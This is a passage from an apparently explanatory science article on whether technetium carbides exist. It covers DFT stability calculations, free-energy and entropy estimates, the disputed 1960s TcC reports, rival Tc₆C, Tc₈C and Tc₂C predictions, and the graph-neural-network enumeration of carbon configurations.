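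The energy of graphite is a weak point in the comparison. Van der Waals forces, a weak attraction between electrons some distance apart, hold the layers of graphite together, and PBE misses most of this attraction. *Li intercalation in graphite* (2014) reports that PBE gives a binding energy between layers of only 1 meV per carbon atom, while the experiment in *Interlayer binding energy of graphite* (2011) gave 44 ± 3 meV. Wang and colleagues used PBE and mention no correction. If graphite's energy were 43 meV per atom lower, separating four units of Tc₆C, which releases one carbon atom as graphite, would require 5 meV instead of 48. Tc₆C would then be favored by only 0.2 meV per technetium atom, which is practically a tie.

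Another common correction has the opposite effect and makes carbides look more stable. DFT also puts the energy of graphite too far below that of diamond, so *Interstitial Carbon in bcc HfNbTiVZr high entropy alloy from first principles* (2020) starts from the computed energy of diamond and subtracts the measured difference of 19 meV per atom. This puts the reference energy of carbon above the computed energy of graphite. Whether Tc₆C lies on the hull therefore depends on the choice of reference energy, which DFT cannot settle. The comparison of Tc₈C with a mixture of Tc₆C and technetium metal is more reliable, because it doesn't involve graphite and the solids are similar. However, Tc₈C is favored by only about 2 meV, which is far smaller than the usual errors of DFT.

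The reliability of a hull also depends on which structures it includes. If researchers overlook a low-energy structure, its neighbours can look stable when they are not. For example, an earlier study predicted that Tc₂Ti is stable, but Levy and colleagues searched a larger set of structures and found that it lies 18 meV per atom above the hull. They tested about 230 structures for each pair of metals, in addition to those known from experiments, and still could not rule out others.

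### Temperature and vibrations

The convex hull of formation energies applies at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, stability depends on the free energy, which also takes into account the number of states that heat makes available to the atoms:

F = E + F_vib − T S_conf

E is the energy from DFT, F_vib is the contribution from the atoms' vibrations, T is the temperature and S_conf is the configurational entropy, which measures how many ways the carbon atoms can occupy the gaps. The phase with the lowest free energy is stable, so a phase with a higher E can become stable as the temperature rises.

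Atoms in a crystal vibrate in collective patterns, each with its own frequency, and physicists call one quantum of such a vibration a phonon. To find the frequencies, researchers shift atoms slightly in the model, compute the forces that pull them back and treat the bonds as springs. The vibrational free energy is then a sum over all the patterns:

F_vib = Σ [½ħω + kT ln(1 − exp(−ħω/kT))]

Here ω is the frequency of a pattern (in radians per second), ħ is the reduced Planck constant and k is the Boltzmann constant. The first term is the vibrational energy that remains at absolute zero. The second becomes more negative as the temperature rises, and it falls fastest for low frequencies, so heating makes crystals with softer bonds relatively more stable. At 2,000 kelvin, a crystal whose frequencies are all 1% lower than another's gains about 5 meV per atom, more than Tc₈C's advantage over its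 competitors.

In the spring model, the crystal keeps its size, but real crystals expand when hot, which usually lowers the frequencies. Wang and colleagues allowed for this with the quasiharmonic approximation, repeating the phonon calculation at several volumes. They found that vibrations make pure cubic technetium more stable than the hexagonal form above 1,775 kelvin.

### The entropy of scattered carbon

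An ordered carbide has its carbon atoms in a repeating pattern, so there is essentially one way to arrange them. In a disordered carbide they are scattered over the gaps, and the number of possible arrangements, W, is enormous. The configurational entropy is k ln W. If all arrangements are equally likely, this comes to

S_conf = −k [c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c)]

per gap, where c is the fraction of gaps that hold carbon. This is the ideal-mixing formula. With one octahedral gap per metal atom, it is also the entropy per technetium atom.

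At the composition Tc₆C, carbon fills one gap in six, so the two terms in the bracket are (1/6) ln(1/6), or −0.299, and (5/6) ln(5/6), or −0.152. The entropy is therefore 0.451k. At 2,000 kelvin, kT is 172 meV, so disorder lowers the free energy by 0.451 × 172, or about 78 meV per technetium atom, which is between four and five times the formation energy of Tc₆C. At room temperature, the same disorder would lower the free energy by about 12 meV.

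Scattering the carbon usually raises the energy, because some atoms end up in unfavourable positions. The disordered form has the lower free energy only if this increase is smaller than the reduction due to entropy. Suppose the average scattered arrangement lies 30 meV per technetium atom above the best ordered one. Ignoring vibrations, the ordered form is then stable below about 770 kelvin and the disordered form above it. If the difference is 60 meV, the transition occurs at about 1,550 kelvin. A search that finds only the lowest-energy arrangement can therefore identify the wrong phase at high temperatures.

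Ideal mixing gives the largest possible entropy for a given composition. In a real crystal, low-energy arrangements are more likely than others, which reduces the effective number of arrangements. An arrangement whose total energy is 100 meV above the lowest is only about 2% as likely as the lowest-energy one at room temperature, but 56% as likely at 2,000 kelvin. If carbon atoms rarely occupy neighbouring gaps, for example, many arrangements in the ideal count hardly ever occur.

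For the same reason, it would be wrong to add the full 78 meV to the 17 meV formation energy of ordered Tc₆C. The sum, −95 meV per technetium atom, combines the energy of perfect order with the entropy of perfect disorder, and no crystal can have both. The ideal mixing formula also cannot show whether hexagonal or cubic technetium is more stable, because both have the same number of gaps and therefore the same ideal entropy at the same carbon content. Their relative stability depends on their vibrations and on the energies of the individual arrangements.

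A more exact method computes the free energy of every arrangement in a block of crystal and adds them up, with more weight for those of low energy:

F = −kT ln Σ gᵢ exp(−Fᵢ/kT)

Fᵢ is the free energy of one distinct arrangement of the whole block, including its vibrations, and gᵢ is the number of its rotated or shifted copies. Hunkao, Patil and Sanvito (2026), in *Machine-learning approach for the phase stability and mechanical properties of disordered alloys*, did this for nickel-palladium alloys. They listed 99,268 distinct arrangements of 24 atoms, relaxed each one and computed its vibrations. This took more than 14 million force calculations, so they used a machine-learned model trained on DFT results for blocks of up to eight atoms. They found that the disordered alloy becomes stable only at around 600 kelvin, first in palladium-rich alloys.

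A small block limits how much disorder the calculation can include. For the 1,820 arrangements of four carbon atoms in 16 gaps, the entropy is k ln 1,820 ÷ 16, or 0.47k per gap. In a large crystal with the same share of filled gaps, the ideal value is 0.56k. At 2,000 kelvin, this difference changes the free energy by 16 meV per technetium atom.

### From free energies to a phase diagram

To build a phase diagram, researchers choose a temperature, compute the free energy of each phase at many carbon contents and draw the convex hull of the results. Each disordered phase gives a curve, because its carbon content can vary, and each ordered carbide gives a single point. Where the hull follows a curve, that phase is stable by itself. Where the hull is a straight line between two phases, both are present, and the ends of the line give their carbon contents. Researchers repeat this at many temperatures,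 and the ends of these lines form the boundaries of the phase diagram.

A simplified example shows how one boundary arises. Suppose that moving a carbon atom from graphite into a gap in technetium costs an energy ε of 0.3 eV, a value chosen only for illustration, and that the carbon mixes ideally. The free energy per technetium atom is then

F(c) = εc + kT [c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c)]

Carbon enters the metal until F(c) reaches its minimum, where c/(1 − c) = exp(−ε/kT), and any further carbon stays in the graphite. The resulting limit is 2.9 at.% carbon at 1,000 kelvin, 8.2 at.% at 1,500 kelvin and 13 at.% at 2,000 kelvin. On a chart of temperature against carbon content, these limits lie on the boundary between technetium with dissolved carbon and a mixture of that metal with graphite. Wang and colleagues used the ideal-mixing formula similarly to estimate a limit of roughly 8 to 11 at.%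 for scattered carbon in cubic technetium at 2,000 kelvin.

An ordered carbide adds another region if its free energy lies below the line between its neighbours. As the temperature rises, entropy lowers the free-energy curves of the disordered phases until they pass below the free energy of the ordered carbide, and its region ends. A shift of a few meV in any of the free energies can move that temperature by a hundred kelvin or more. At the composition of Tc₆C, ideal disorder lowers the free energy by about 0.039 meV per technetium atom per kelvin, so an error of 4 meV per technetium atom moves the temperature by about 100 kelvin.

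### Stable and metastable phases

Some solids above the hull last almost indefinitely. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it does not turn into graphite at room temperature because strong bonds between its atoms would have to break first. Such a phase is called metastable. Phonon calculations help distinguish a metastable crystal from one that would collapse at once. If a calculated frequency is imaginary (the square root of a negative number), some small movement of the atoms lowers the energy, so the crystal is not metastable.

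Chemists may therefore be able to make carbides that lie a little above the hull. *Vacancy-Controlled Superconductivity in Rock-Salt Carbides* (2025) calculates that rock-salt scandium carbide with equal numbers of metal and carbon atoms lies more than 300 meV per atom above the hull, but only 7 meV per atom above it when half of the carbon is missing. The study suggests such carbon-poor crystals may explain experiments that reported superconductivity in scandium carbide.

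Metastability also makes it harder to compare a phase diagram with a real sample. The diagram shows the state that atoms reach given enough time to move. Atoms move much more slowly in a cold solid, so a sample that cools quickly can keep the structure it had in the furnace. Hunkao and colleagues calculated that the nickel–palladium alloy they studied is metastable at room temperature. Similarly, a chemist who heats technetium with carbon and examines the cooled product may find a phase that is stable only when hot.

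## Does technetium carbide exist?

Technetium takes up some carbon when chemists heat the two together, but researchers dispute whether it forms the monocarbide TcC. Chemists reported TcC in the 1960s, but it probably never existed. They had found a cubic crystal containing an unknown amount of carbon. Researchers have since interpreted such crystals as a compound, as pure metal, or as metal with carbon dissolved in it.

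### The cubic crystals of the 1960s

Wang and colleagues trace the claim to a 1962 report by Trzebiatowski and Rudziński and a 1966 paper by Giorgi and Szklarz. Both pairs described a cubic phase and took it for TcC with the rock-salt structure, in which the metal atoms have cubic stacking and carbon fills every octahedral gap. Giorgi and Szklarz concluded that this phase is stable above 1,835 °C (2,108 K). However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write in *A new hard phase and physical properties of Tc2C* that the 1962 report described both hexagonal and cubic forms, and that Giorgi and Szklarz assigned the cubic one a body-centred structure instead.

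The confusion was possible because X-ray diffraction, the usual way to identify a crystal, hardly detects carbon next to technetium. X-rays scatter from electrons, and the intensity from an atom grows roughly with the square of its number of electrons. Technetium has 43 electrons and carbon has 6, so a technetium atom scatters about 50 times as strongly. A diffraction pattern therefore shows the positions and spacing of the metal atoms. Carbon pushes these atoms apart, so chemists infer the carbon content from the spacing, but this fails if something else also changes the spacing.

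Most later researchers accepted that TcC exists, and theorists calculated its hardness and other properties. But the cubic phase also appeared in thin films of technetium and carbon. *Critical magnetic fields, electric resistance, and density of electronic states*, a 1983 Soviet study of superconductivity, describes such films in three metastable states: hexagonal technetium with more dissolved carbon than it would normally hold, an amorphous solid and a cubic phase. A cubic crystal in such a film is not necessarily the most stable form of the material.

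Around 2001, Tarasov, Muravlev, German and Popova used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data to argue instead that the cubic phase was technetium metal. In an NMR experiment, nuclei in a strong magnetic field absorb radio waves at a frequency that depends on the electrons around them, so a technetium nucleus surrounded by carbon atoms should absorb at a different frequency from one in the metal. Konstantin German also worked on both of the main studies that followed, so the case against TcC comes partly from one circle of researchers.

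### Samples with known amounts of carbon

In 2005, German and colleagues annealed technetium with different amounts of carbon, up to 50 at.%. When Wang and colleagues later repeated the procedure, the sample with 50 at.% carbon fused poorly and broke up easily, which they took as a sign that it was a mixture of carbide and graphite.

The 2005 experiments produced a phase that nobody had described before. Its unit cell, the smallest box that repeats to build the crystal, is orthorhombic, with right angles and edges of three different lengths. The edges measured 2.805, 4.958 and 4.474 ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre) in a sample with 1.38% carbon by weight, and 2.815, 4.963 and 4.482 Å in one with 1.96%. Each cell holds four technetium atoms, so the volume per technetium atom was 15.55 Å³ in the first sample and 15.65 Å³ in the second, compared with about 14.3 Å³ in ordinary hexagonal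 technetium.

This phase is hexagonal technetium stretched by about 2% in one direction. A rectangular box can also describe a hexagonal crystal if one edge is √3, or about 1.732, times as long as another. In the two samples, the ratios are 1.77 and 1.76.

German and colleagues called it a new phase of technetium metal, although the second sample had almost exactly the composition Tc₆C, so the choice between "metal" and "carbide" was already partly arbitrary. In the same issue, *Quantum Chemical Model of Technetium Carbide* (Plekhanov and German, 2005) analysed the carbide's bonding to clarify the proposed formula.

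The cell sizes don't follow the carbon content closely. The second sample had 43% more carbon per technetium atom than the first, but its cell was only 0.6% larger. One possible reason is that the first sample still contained some plain metal, so its orthorhombic crystals held more carbon than the sample's average. Another is that something other than carbon caused part of the expansion.

Above about 17 at.% carbon, the samples contained free carbon and the unit cell stopped growing, at about 15.75 Å³ per technetium atom. Wang and colleagues identify this limit with Tc₆C, which they say contains 16.7 at.% carbon. But one in seven atoms in Tc₆C is carbon, or 14.3 at.%; 16.7 is the number of carbon atoms per hundred technetium atoms. The limit agrees with Tc₆C if the measured 17 at.% was also counted relative to technetium, but is close to Tc₅C if it is a share of all atoms.

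### Technetium among its neighbours

In a 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues first considered the broader question of why some transition metals form carbides and others do not. Transition metals are in the middle block of the periodic table, and their bonding depends largely on electrons in d-orbitals. These orbitals fill up from left to right across the block, and the bonds between metal and carbon become weaker. A carbon atom that enters a metal weakens the bonds between the metal atoms, so the bonds it forms have to be strong enough to compensate.

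The team calculated two energies to measure this balance. The first is the formation energy of the monocarbide from metal and graphite. The second is the energy needed to put one carbon atom into an octahedral gap in a block of 16 metal atoms. These are the results for technetium and its neighbours in the same row:

| Metal | Formation energy of the monocarbide, eV | Energy to insert one carbon atom, eV |
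|---|---|---|
| Zirconium | −1.63 | negative |
| Niobium | −1.06 | negative |
| Molybdenum | −0.18 | +1.65 |
| Technetium | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| Ruthenium | +0.51 | +1.70 |

The formation energy rises steadily, becoming positive between molybdenum and technetium. The insertion energy varies less regularly. In molybdenum monocarbide, carbon sits inside triangular prisms of metal atoms, which is consistent with the high energy needed to put it in an octahedral gap. Both energies are unfavorable for ruthenium. Wang and colleagues also point to how strongly the metal atoms bind to each other. Separating ruthenium into individual atoms takes 7.86 eV per atom, compared with 5.03 eV for iron, which lies above it in the periodic table and forms a metal-rich carbide, Fe₃C.

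The team concluded that technetium, a borderline case, can accept a little carbon but cannot form a monocarbide. The claim that it can accept carbon depends on an insertion energy of −0.02 eV, which is too close to zero to trust. A correction of about 0.04 eV per carbon atom for the attraction between graphite layers would make it positive.

The +0.27 eV for TcC is much larger, but it is for two atoms, or 135 meV per atom. That is about DFT's usual error in the energy of forming a compound from its elements. The trend across the row makes a stable TcC unlikely, but the calculation alone cannot rule it out.

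### The structure search

Wang and colleagues searched for the carbides technetium might form instead using USPEX, a program that finds low-energy crystals by imitating evolution, without a prior guess about their structure. The first generation was 80 random crystals with any proportion of technetium to carbon and up to 20 atoms in the repeating unit. The researchers used DFT to relax each crystal and calculate its energy.

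The program then produced 59 more generations of 50 crystals each. It made 30% of each generation by combining pieces of earlier crystals and another 30% at random with some symmetry imposed. It made 20% by moving atoms along the directions in which the crystal resisted least, and the last 20% by swapping atoms of one element for the other. The search covered 3,030 structures in all.

The search found three low-carbon carbides, Tc₁₀C, Tc₈C and Tc₆C. The same kind of search for carbides of rhenium, the element below technetium in the periodic table, found no stable ones.

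These crystals contain so little carbon that the 20-atom limit allows at most two carbon atoms in a repeating unit of Tc₈C or Tc₆C, and only one in Tc₁₀C. The search could find simple ordered patterns, but it could not test more complicated ones or determine how many disordered arrangements have nearly the same energy.

### What the X-rays rule out

The strongest evidence against TcC comes from diffraction. X-rays reflect from planes of atoms at an angle that depends on the distance between the planes:

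λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between neighbouring planes and θ is the angle between the beam and the planes. Diffraction patterns are usually plotted against 2θ. Wang and colleagues simulated the patterns for a wavelength of 1.54 Å and found the strongest peak at about 40° for pure cubic technetium and at about 36° for rock-salt TcC. German's group had annealed technetium with 50 at.% carbon, and the main peak in its pattern was at about 40°.

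A peak at 40° corresponds to a cubic cell with an edge of about 3.90 Å, and one at 36° to an edge of 4.32 Å. TcC would need a volume of about 20 Å³ per technetium atom, far more than in any of the 2005 samples. The difference is too large to be an ordinary DFT error. Carbon did not fill all the gaps in the metal, even when as many carbon atoms as technetium atoms were available.

The team also measured X-ray absorption in a new sample with 50 at.% carbon. When a technetium atom absorbs an X-ray, it can release an electron. The electron's wave scatters off neighbouring atoms, producing ripples in the absorption spectrum that reveal how far away those atoms are. Each technetium atom had 12 technetium neighbours at 2.72 Å, as in a close-packed metal, whereas in TcC they would be about 3.05 Å away. The spectrum closely resembled an earlier reference spectrum of technetium carbide. Wang and colleagues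 took this resemblance as evidence that samples with 17 and 50 at.% carbon contain the same carbide.

The same measurement, however, fits Tc₆C poorly. Close-packed atoms 2.72 Å apart occupy 14.2 Å³ each, almost exactly as in ordinary technetium metal. The team calculated 15.72 Å³ for Tc₆C, which would put the atoms 2.81 Å apart on average, and this method can normally detect a difference of 0.09 Å. The sample may have been mostly plain metal and graphite. The fitted structure also contains no carbon neighbours, but this is weak evidence against Tc₆C, because a technetium atom in Tc₆C has only one carbon neighbour on average and carbon scatters electrons weakly.

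Wang and colleagues present the cell volumes as further support for Tc₆C, because their calculated 15.72 Å³ is very close to the measured 15.75 Å³. Part of that agreement is luck, because their calculation overestimates the volume of the pure metal by about 2%, giving 14.59 Å³ where the measured value is 14.3 Å³. If it overestimates the volume of Tc₆C by the same proportion, the true value is about 15.4 Å³. Carbon would then expand the metal by 8%, but the measured expansion is 10%.

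### "Technetium carbide does not exist"

Press coverage broadened the paper's claim. *Physicists undiscover technetium carbide* opens by stating that the team had proved technetium carbide does not exist and that earlier researchers had mistaken pure technetium for it. It later states that Tc₁₀C, Tc₈C and Tc₆C can be made. Both statements can be true only if "technetium carbide" in the opening means the monocarbide. The article also gives a positive energy for inserting carbon into technetium, whereas the paper gives −0.02 eV.

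Chemistry World's *Proof that the compound cannot exist after all* names the compound more precisely. It quotes Artem Oganov, who developed USPEX and led the team, as saying that the monocarbide "does not exist – it just cannot". Ivan Oleynik, a materials physicist at the University of South Florida, told the magazine he thought the work had settled the controversy.

Even for the monocarbide, the claim that it cannot exist is too strong, because a compound with a positive formation energy may still be metastable. For example, the USPEX search found no stable rhenium carbide, but Zhang and colleagues cite experiments that measured how strongly Re₂C resists compression. A metastable TcC is therefore conceivable, perhaps at high pressure. The diffraction results show only that the cubic phase in German's samples was not TcC.

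### How much carbon is in the "pure" metal?

Even if the cubic phase is not TcC, it could contain a good deal of carbon. Wang and colleagues argue that it is elemental technetium because they calculated that technetium changes to cubic stacking at 1,775 K without carbon. They also note that German's group found a cubic phase in samples with widely varying carbon contents, which would be strange for a compound with a fixed formula.

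But the calculated temperature is 333 kelvin below the 2,108 K that Giorgi and Szklarz reported. Wang and colleagues suggest that scattered carbon atoms may explain the difference. This would require carbon to dissolve more easily in hexagonal technetium than in cubic technetium, because the reverse would lower the temperature at which the cubic phase appears. Their paper does not compare scattered carbon in the two forms.

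The AIRI and Skoltech researchers' limit for scattered carbon in cubic technetium at 2,000 K was roughly 8 to 11 at.%. The upper value is the composition of Tc₈C, so the phase they call elemental technetium could contain as much carbon as one they call a carbide. They also predict that the carbides break down into cubic technetium and graphite above 2,000 K. But if the upper limit is correct, heating Tc₈C would release no graphite, and its carbon would instead become disordered as the metal changed its stacking.

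The position of the main diffraction peak does little to distinguish the two descriptions. In the calculated carbides, each carbon atom adds 6.5–6.8 Å³ to the volume. If the effect is similar in cubic technetium, 8–11 at.% carbon would move the main peak from 40° to about 39.4°. An instrument can easily measure that shift, but the comparison is with a calculated pattern, whose 2% error in volume can move the peak by almost 0.3°. Diffraction therefore rules out TcC, whose peak is 4° away, much more convincingly than it shows that the cubic phase is free of carbon.

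"Cubic metal" and "cubic carbide" then differ only in how much carbon the crystals contain. That amount could be determined only by measuring the carbon inside the cubic crystals separately from any graphite between them.

### A rival prediction: Tc₂C

In 2016 *RSC Advances*, the journal that published the case against TcC, also published a prediction by Zhang and colleagues of Tc₂C, a carbide much richer in carbon than Tc₆C. They still treated TcC as a compound first made in 1962. They looked for the best structure of Tc₂C with a particle-swarm search, in which a population of trial crystals moves towards the best ones found so far. The search covered repeating units with up to 12 atoms.

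The best structure was hexagonal, with each carbon atom at the centre of a triangular prism of six technetium atoms, 2.14 Å from each. Its vibrations had no imaginary frequencies, so the crystal should not collapse. The calculated hardness was 24 gigapascals, which the group compares with that of known hard materials. The carbide's formation energy from hexagonal technetium and graphite was negative at ordinary pressure, so the group concluded that chemists should be able to make it at that pressure.

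That conclusion doesn't follow, because the group compared Tc₂C only with the two elements. Tc₂C must also be more stable than a mixture of Tc₆C and graphite. Wang and colleagues calculated a formation energy of −17 meV per technetium atom for Tc₆C, so the formation energy of Tc₂C would have to be below −34 meV per formula unit. The USPEX search could also have generated this structure, which has only six atoms in its repeating unit, but Tc₂C is not among the carbides it predicted.

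Tc₂C is more plausible under pressure, which lowers its formation energy further. In *Synthesis and chemical stability of technetium nitrides*, Siska, Smith and colleagues made a nitride with the same arrangement of atoms, Tc₂N, by squeezing technetium in nitrogen between two diamonds and heating it with a laser. It formed at pressures as low as 8.5 gigapascals, about 84,000 times atmospheric pressure, and at 1,000 K. The experiment shows that technetium can adopt this structure with a small atom in the gaps, but it does not confirm the prediction for the carbide.

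### Cubic technetium with almost nothing in it

The 2021 nitride experiments also produced a cubic phase that bears on the old dispute. At pressures between about 4 and 9 gigapascals, hot technetium in nitrogen changed from hexagonal to cubic stacking and stayed cubic after the pressure was released. Its cell had an edge of 3.946 Å, which gives a volume of 15.4 Å³ per technetium atom. Siska and colleagues examined the X-rays that a recovered sample emitted under an electron beam and detected no nitrogen. The sample therefore contained no more than about 2 at.% nitrogen, although a cell this large would usually be taken to contain plenty.

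The group had earlier heated technetium in argon, which does not react with it, and obtained a slightly distorted cubic form with an even larger volume of 15.9 Å³. They call it β-technetium and consider it a second form of the pure element. Its volume is larger than that calculated for Tc₆C, although the group had not added any carbon.

| Material | Volume per technetium atom, Å³ | Source |
|---|---|---|
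| Hexagonal metal, measured | 14.3 | Siska and colleagues |
| Cubic technetium with at most a trace of nitrogen | 15.4 | Siska and colleagues |
| Orthorhombic phase, 1.38% carbon by weight | 15.55 | German and colleagues |
| Orthorhombic phase, 1.96% carbon by weight | 15.65 | German and colleagues |
| Tc₆C, calculated | 15.72 | Wang and colleagues |
| β-technetium, made in argon | 15.9 | Siska and colleagues |

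Magnetism is one possible explanation. In the paper's *Supplemental Information* (2021), the group proposes that each atom in β-technetium acts as a small magnet, that the magnets in neighbouring layers point in opposite directions, and that this swells and distorts the cubic crystal as it cools. Without magnetism, their calculations reproduced the observed volume of the cubic phase only with about 11 at.% nitrogen, at least five times what the measurement allows. A calculation that ignored magnetism could overestimate carbon content in the same way.

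The explanation is still tentative. A model with magnetism and 0.9 at.% nitrogen reduced the volume of β-technetium by only 0.2%, whereas the real phases differ by about 3%. The hot metal could also have absorbed carbon from the diamonds in the apparatus, which would be a more ordinary explanation for the large volumes.

The new results also cast doubt on a cubic technetium nitride that Trzebiatowski and Rudziński described in 1964, two years after they reported TcC. They and later chemists found cell edges between 3.980 and 3.985 Å, which suggested a composition near TcN₀.₇₆. Siska and colleagues saw no reaction between technetium and nitrogen below about 4 gigapascals, so they attribute the old nitride to impurities, probably including oxygen. Its cell is almost the same size as that of German's carbon-rich samples, whose volume of 15.75 Å³ per technetium atom corresponds to an edge of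 3.98 Å in a cubic crystal. Chemists may have given different formulas to very similar cubic technetium because they had prepared it with different elements.

Cubic technetium also appears at temperatures where the pure metal should be hexagonal. One preparation of the supposed nitride was cubic at 380 to 600 °C and became hexagonal at 800 °C. In *Route to Stabilization of Nanotechnetium in an Amorphous Carbon Matrix*, decomposing organic salts of technetium gave a fine technetium–carbon solid that was cubic after annealing at 800 to 1,400 °C, with a unit-cell edge of 4.01 ± 0.03 Å. All of these temperatures are below 1,775 K (about 1,500 °C), where calculations predict that pure technetium becomes cubic. This is hard to explain if the cubic phase is only a high-temperature form of the pure element, so something must have kept the crystals cubic, perhaps carbon or other impurities, or their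 small size.

### Open questions in 2025

By 2025 there was strong evidence that the old cubic phase was not TcC, and fairly good evidence that technetium could take up at least 14 at.% carbon. The identity of the low-carbon phases was much less certain. Calculations favoured ordered Tc₈C, and perhaps Tc₆C, by a few meV per atom at absolute zero, but no experiment had located the carbon atoms in such a crystal. It was also unclear whether carbon stays ordered in hot technetium, and whether it makes the cubic metal more or less stable relative to the hexagonal one.

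The available calculations left the last question open because Wang and colleagues had searched only small repeating units and had estimated the solubility of scattered carbon only in the cubic metal. The abstract of the Tc–C study calls a full understanding of the system still "elusive". The study set out to compare carbon in both kinds of stacking by the same method, at concentrations up to 20 at.%. This range includes Tc₈C, Tc₆C and the measured solubility limit, but not Tc₂C.

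## How did the neural network search hundreds of thousands of structures?

The researchers first listed every distinct way to place carbon atoms in a small block of technetium. They computed the energies of a few hundred of these configurations with DFT and trained a neural network to estimate the rest. They needed energies for the whole list because the free energy of a disordered crystal depends on all its configurations, not just the one with the lowest energy.

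According to the abstract of the Tc–C study, the list contained 320,149 hexagonal and 11,937 cubic structures, or 332,086 in total. Skoltech estimates that DFT alone would have taken years. *Accelerating crystal structure prediction by machine-learning interatomic potentials with active learning* (Podryabinkin, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2019) explains why DFT is so slow. The computing time for one calculation grows with the cube of the number of atoms, and a program must repeat the calculation many times to relax one structure. A computer that could relax 100 structures a day would need nine years for the whole list, but only a week for 664 structures, the most that "less than 0.2%" allows.

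### Listing the configurations

The abstract does not give the size of the blocks, but it can be worked out from the totals. A hexagonal block three unit cells wide in both directions within the layers and two cells high has 36 technetium atoms and 36 octahedral gaps. At the study's upper limit of 20 at.% carbon, nine of the gaps are filled, and there are 94,143,280 ways to choose them. Including the placements of one to eight carbon atoms brings the total to about 135 million.

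Most of these placements are copies of one another. The block has 432 symmetry operations (18 shifts, each combined with 24 rotations and reflections), so an irregular pattern appears 432 times in different positions and orientations. A standard result called Burnside's lemma gives the number of patterns that are really different:

distinct configurations = (1/G) Σ n(g)

Here G is the number of symmetry operations, and n(g) is the number of placements that operation g leaves unchanged. For one to nine carbon atoms, the formula gives 320,149. For a cubic block with 32 technetium atoms and one to eight carbon atoms, it gives 11,937. Both numbers match the published totals exactly, so the team almost certainly used these blocks and placed carbon only in octahedral gaps.

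| Carbon atoms in the hexagonal block | Carbon, at.% | Possible placements | Distinct configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 630 | 8 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 7,140 | 35 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 58,905 | 207 |
| 6 (Tc₆C) | 14.3 | 1,947,792 | 4,978 |
| 8 | 18.2 | 30,260,340 | 72,158 |
| 9 (Tc₄C) | 20.0 | 94,143,280 | 221,501 |

More than two-thirds of the structures in the hexagonal list have the maximum carbon content. The cubic list is much shorter because its block is slightly smaller and has 1,536 symmetry operations.

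The list is complete only for these two blocks, although the abstract calls it the "complete compositional/configurational space". A hexagonal block with 36 technetium atoms cannot represent Tc₈C, which would need four and a half carbon atoms. Its nearest compositions have 10.0 and 12.2 at.% carbon. The cubic block can represent Tc₈C but not Tc₆C. The list also leaves out any pattern that does not fit the block, such as a hexagonal one that repeats every two cells within a layer.

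Some searches shorten the list further with rules of thumb. In *Graph Neural Network Determine the Ground State Structures of Boron or Nitride Substitute C60 Fullerenes*, Sai, Du and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the atoms in a ball-shaped carbon molecule with boron or nitrogen. They excluded every structure in which two of the new atoms were neighbours, which left about 15,000. Such a rule saves work, but it can discard the best structure if its assumption is wrong. The totals for the technetium search show that it used no such rule.

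### Crystals as graphs

AIRI's materials group generally uses graph neural networks for these problems. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. *Predicting and Interpreting Energy Barriers of Metallic Glasses with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes the usual way to represent a solid as a graph. Each atom is a node labelled with its element, and an edge joins any two atoms that are close together and records the displacement between them. A crystal is a repeating block of atoms, so atoms at the side of the block also have edges to atoms in the next copy.

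The network gives each atom a list of numbers, which at first depends only on the element. It then updates the lists several times, and in a simple version each update has the form

hᵢ′ = U(hᵢ, Σⱼ M(hᵢ, hⱼ, dᵢⱼ))

Here hᵢ is the list for atom i, dᵢⱼ is its distance from neighbour j, and the sum runs over all its neighbours. M and U are functions with many adjustable parameters. After one update, an atom's list depends on its neighbours, and after two it also depends on their neighbours. Finally, the network converts each atom's list into an energy and adds up these energies. Training adjusts the parameters until the totals are close to the DFT energies of the training structures.

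The network uses the same M and U for every atom, so what it learns from one configuration helps it with others that contain similar groups of atoms. Rotating the crystal or renumbering its atoms doesn't change the predicted energy, a property that *Crystal structure prediction by combining graph network and optimization algorithm* points out for a network of this type. Without this property, the network would have to learn all 432 copies of a pattern separately.

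Distances alone can describe an arrangement of atoms poorly. In cubic technetium, each metal atom has six octahedral gaps around it, all equally far away. If two of them hold carbon, the carbon atoms can be on opposite sides of the metal atom or at right angles around it. The metal atom has the same neighbours at the same distances in both cases, so a network that uses only distances has to detect the difference indirectly, such as from the distance between the two carbon atoms.

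Newer networks, called equivariant, also store directional quantities that rotate with the crystal. *Learning Ordering in Crystalline Materials with Symmetry-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (2024) hypothesizes that a network needs this ability to distinguish different orderings of the same atoms. Distinguishing orderings is the central task for technetium carbides, because configurations with the same carbon content and stacking differ only in where the carbon is.

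The AIRI group used an equivariant network called Allegro in its earlier work on tungsten boride, according to *Predicting & synthesizing ultra-hard materials*, a post about that project. The group may also have used Allegro for technetium, but the abstract and the press release mention only machine learning and a neural network.

The list places every atom at an ideal position, but carbon pushes the metal atoms apart, and the relevant energy is the one after they have moved. The researchers wanted to avoid relaxing all 332,086 structures with DFT. In *Phase Diagrams of Alloys and Their Hydrides via On-Lattice Graph Neural Networks*, Witman, Bartelt and colleagues avoided this step for metal alloys and for alloys that absorb hydrogen by training simple graph networks to predict the energy of the relaxed structure directly from the ideal positions. Hydrogen in a metal resembles carbon in technetium,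 since both are small atoms that occupy gaps between the metal atoms.

### Training on a few hundred structures

A few hundred examples is a small training set for a neural network. *Predicting energy and stability of known and hypothetical crystals using graph neural network* reports that a network for inorganic crystals in general needed at least 10,000 training structures to bring its average error below 50 meV per atom. An error of that size would be too large here, because the competing technetium carbides differ in energy by only a few meV per atom.

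The technetium problem is much narrower because every structure contains the same two elements, and the metal atoms stack in one of only two ways. The network only has to learn how the energy changes when carbon atoms move to different gaps between the metal atoms, not how oxides differ from alloys.

The group had already used this approach successfully in *Graph neural networks for predicting structural stability of Cd- and Zn-doped γ-CsPbI3* (2023), a study of a semiconductor made of caesium, lead and iodine. The material is promising for optoelectronic devices but turns into a less useful form at room temperature. The researchers tested whether replacing some of the lead with cadmium or zinc would prevent this change. They ran DFT on all of the roughly 200 structures with few substitutions, then used networks trained on the results to predict the energies of about 74,000 structures with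 more substitutions. The typical error was about 0.7 meV per atom, compared with an energy difference of about 15 meV per atom between the two forms of the pure compound.

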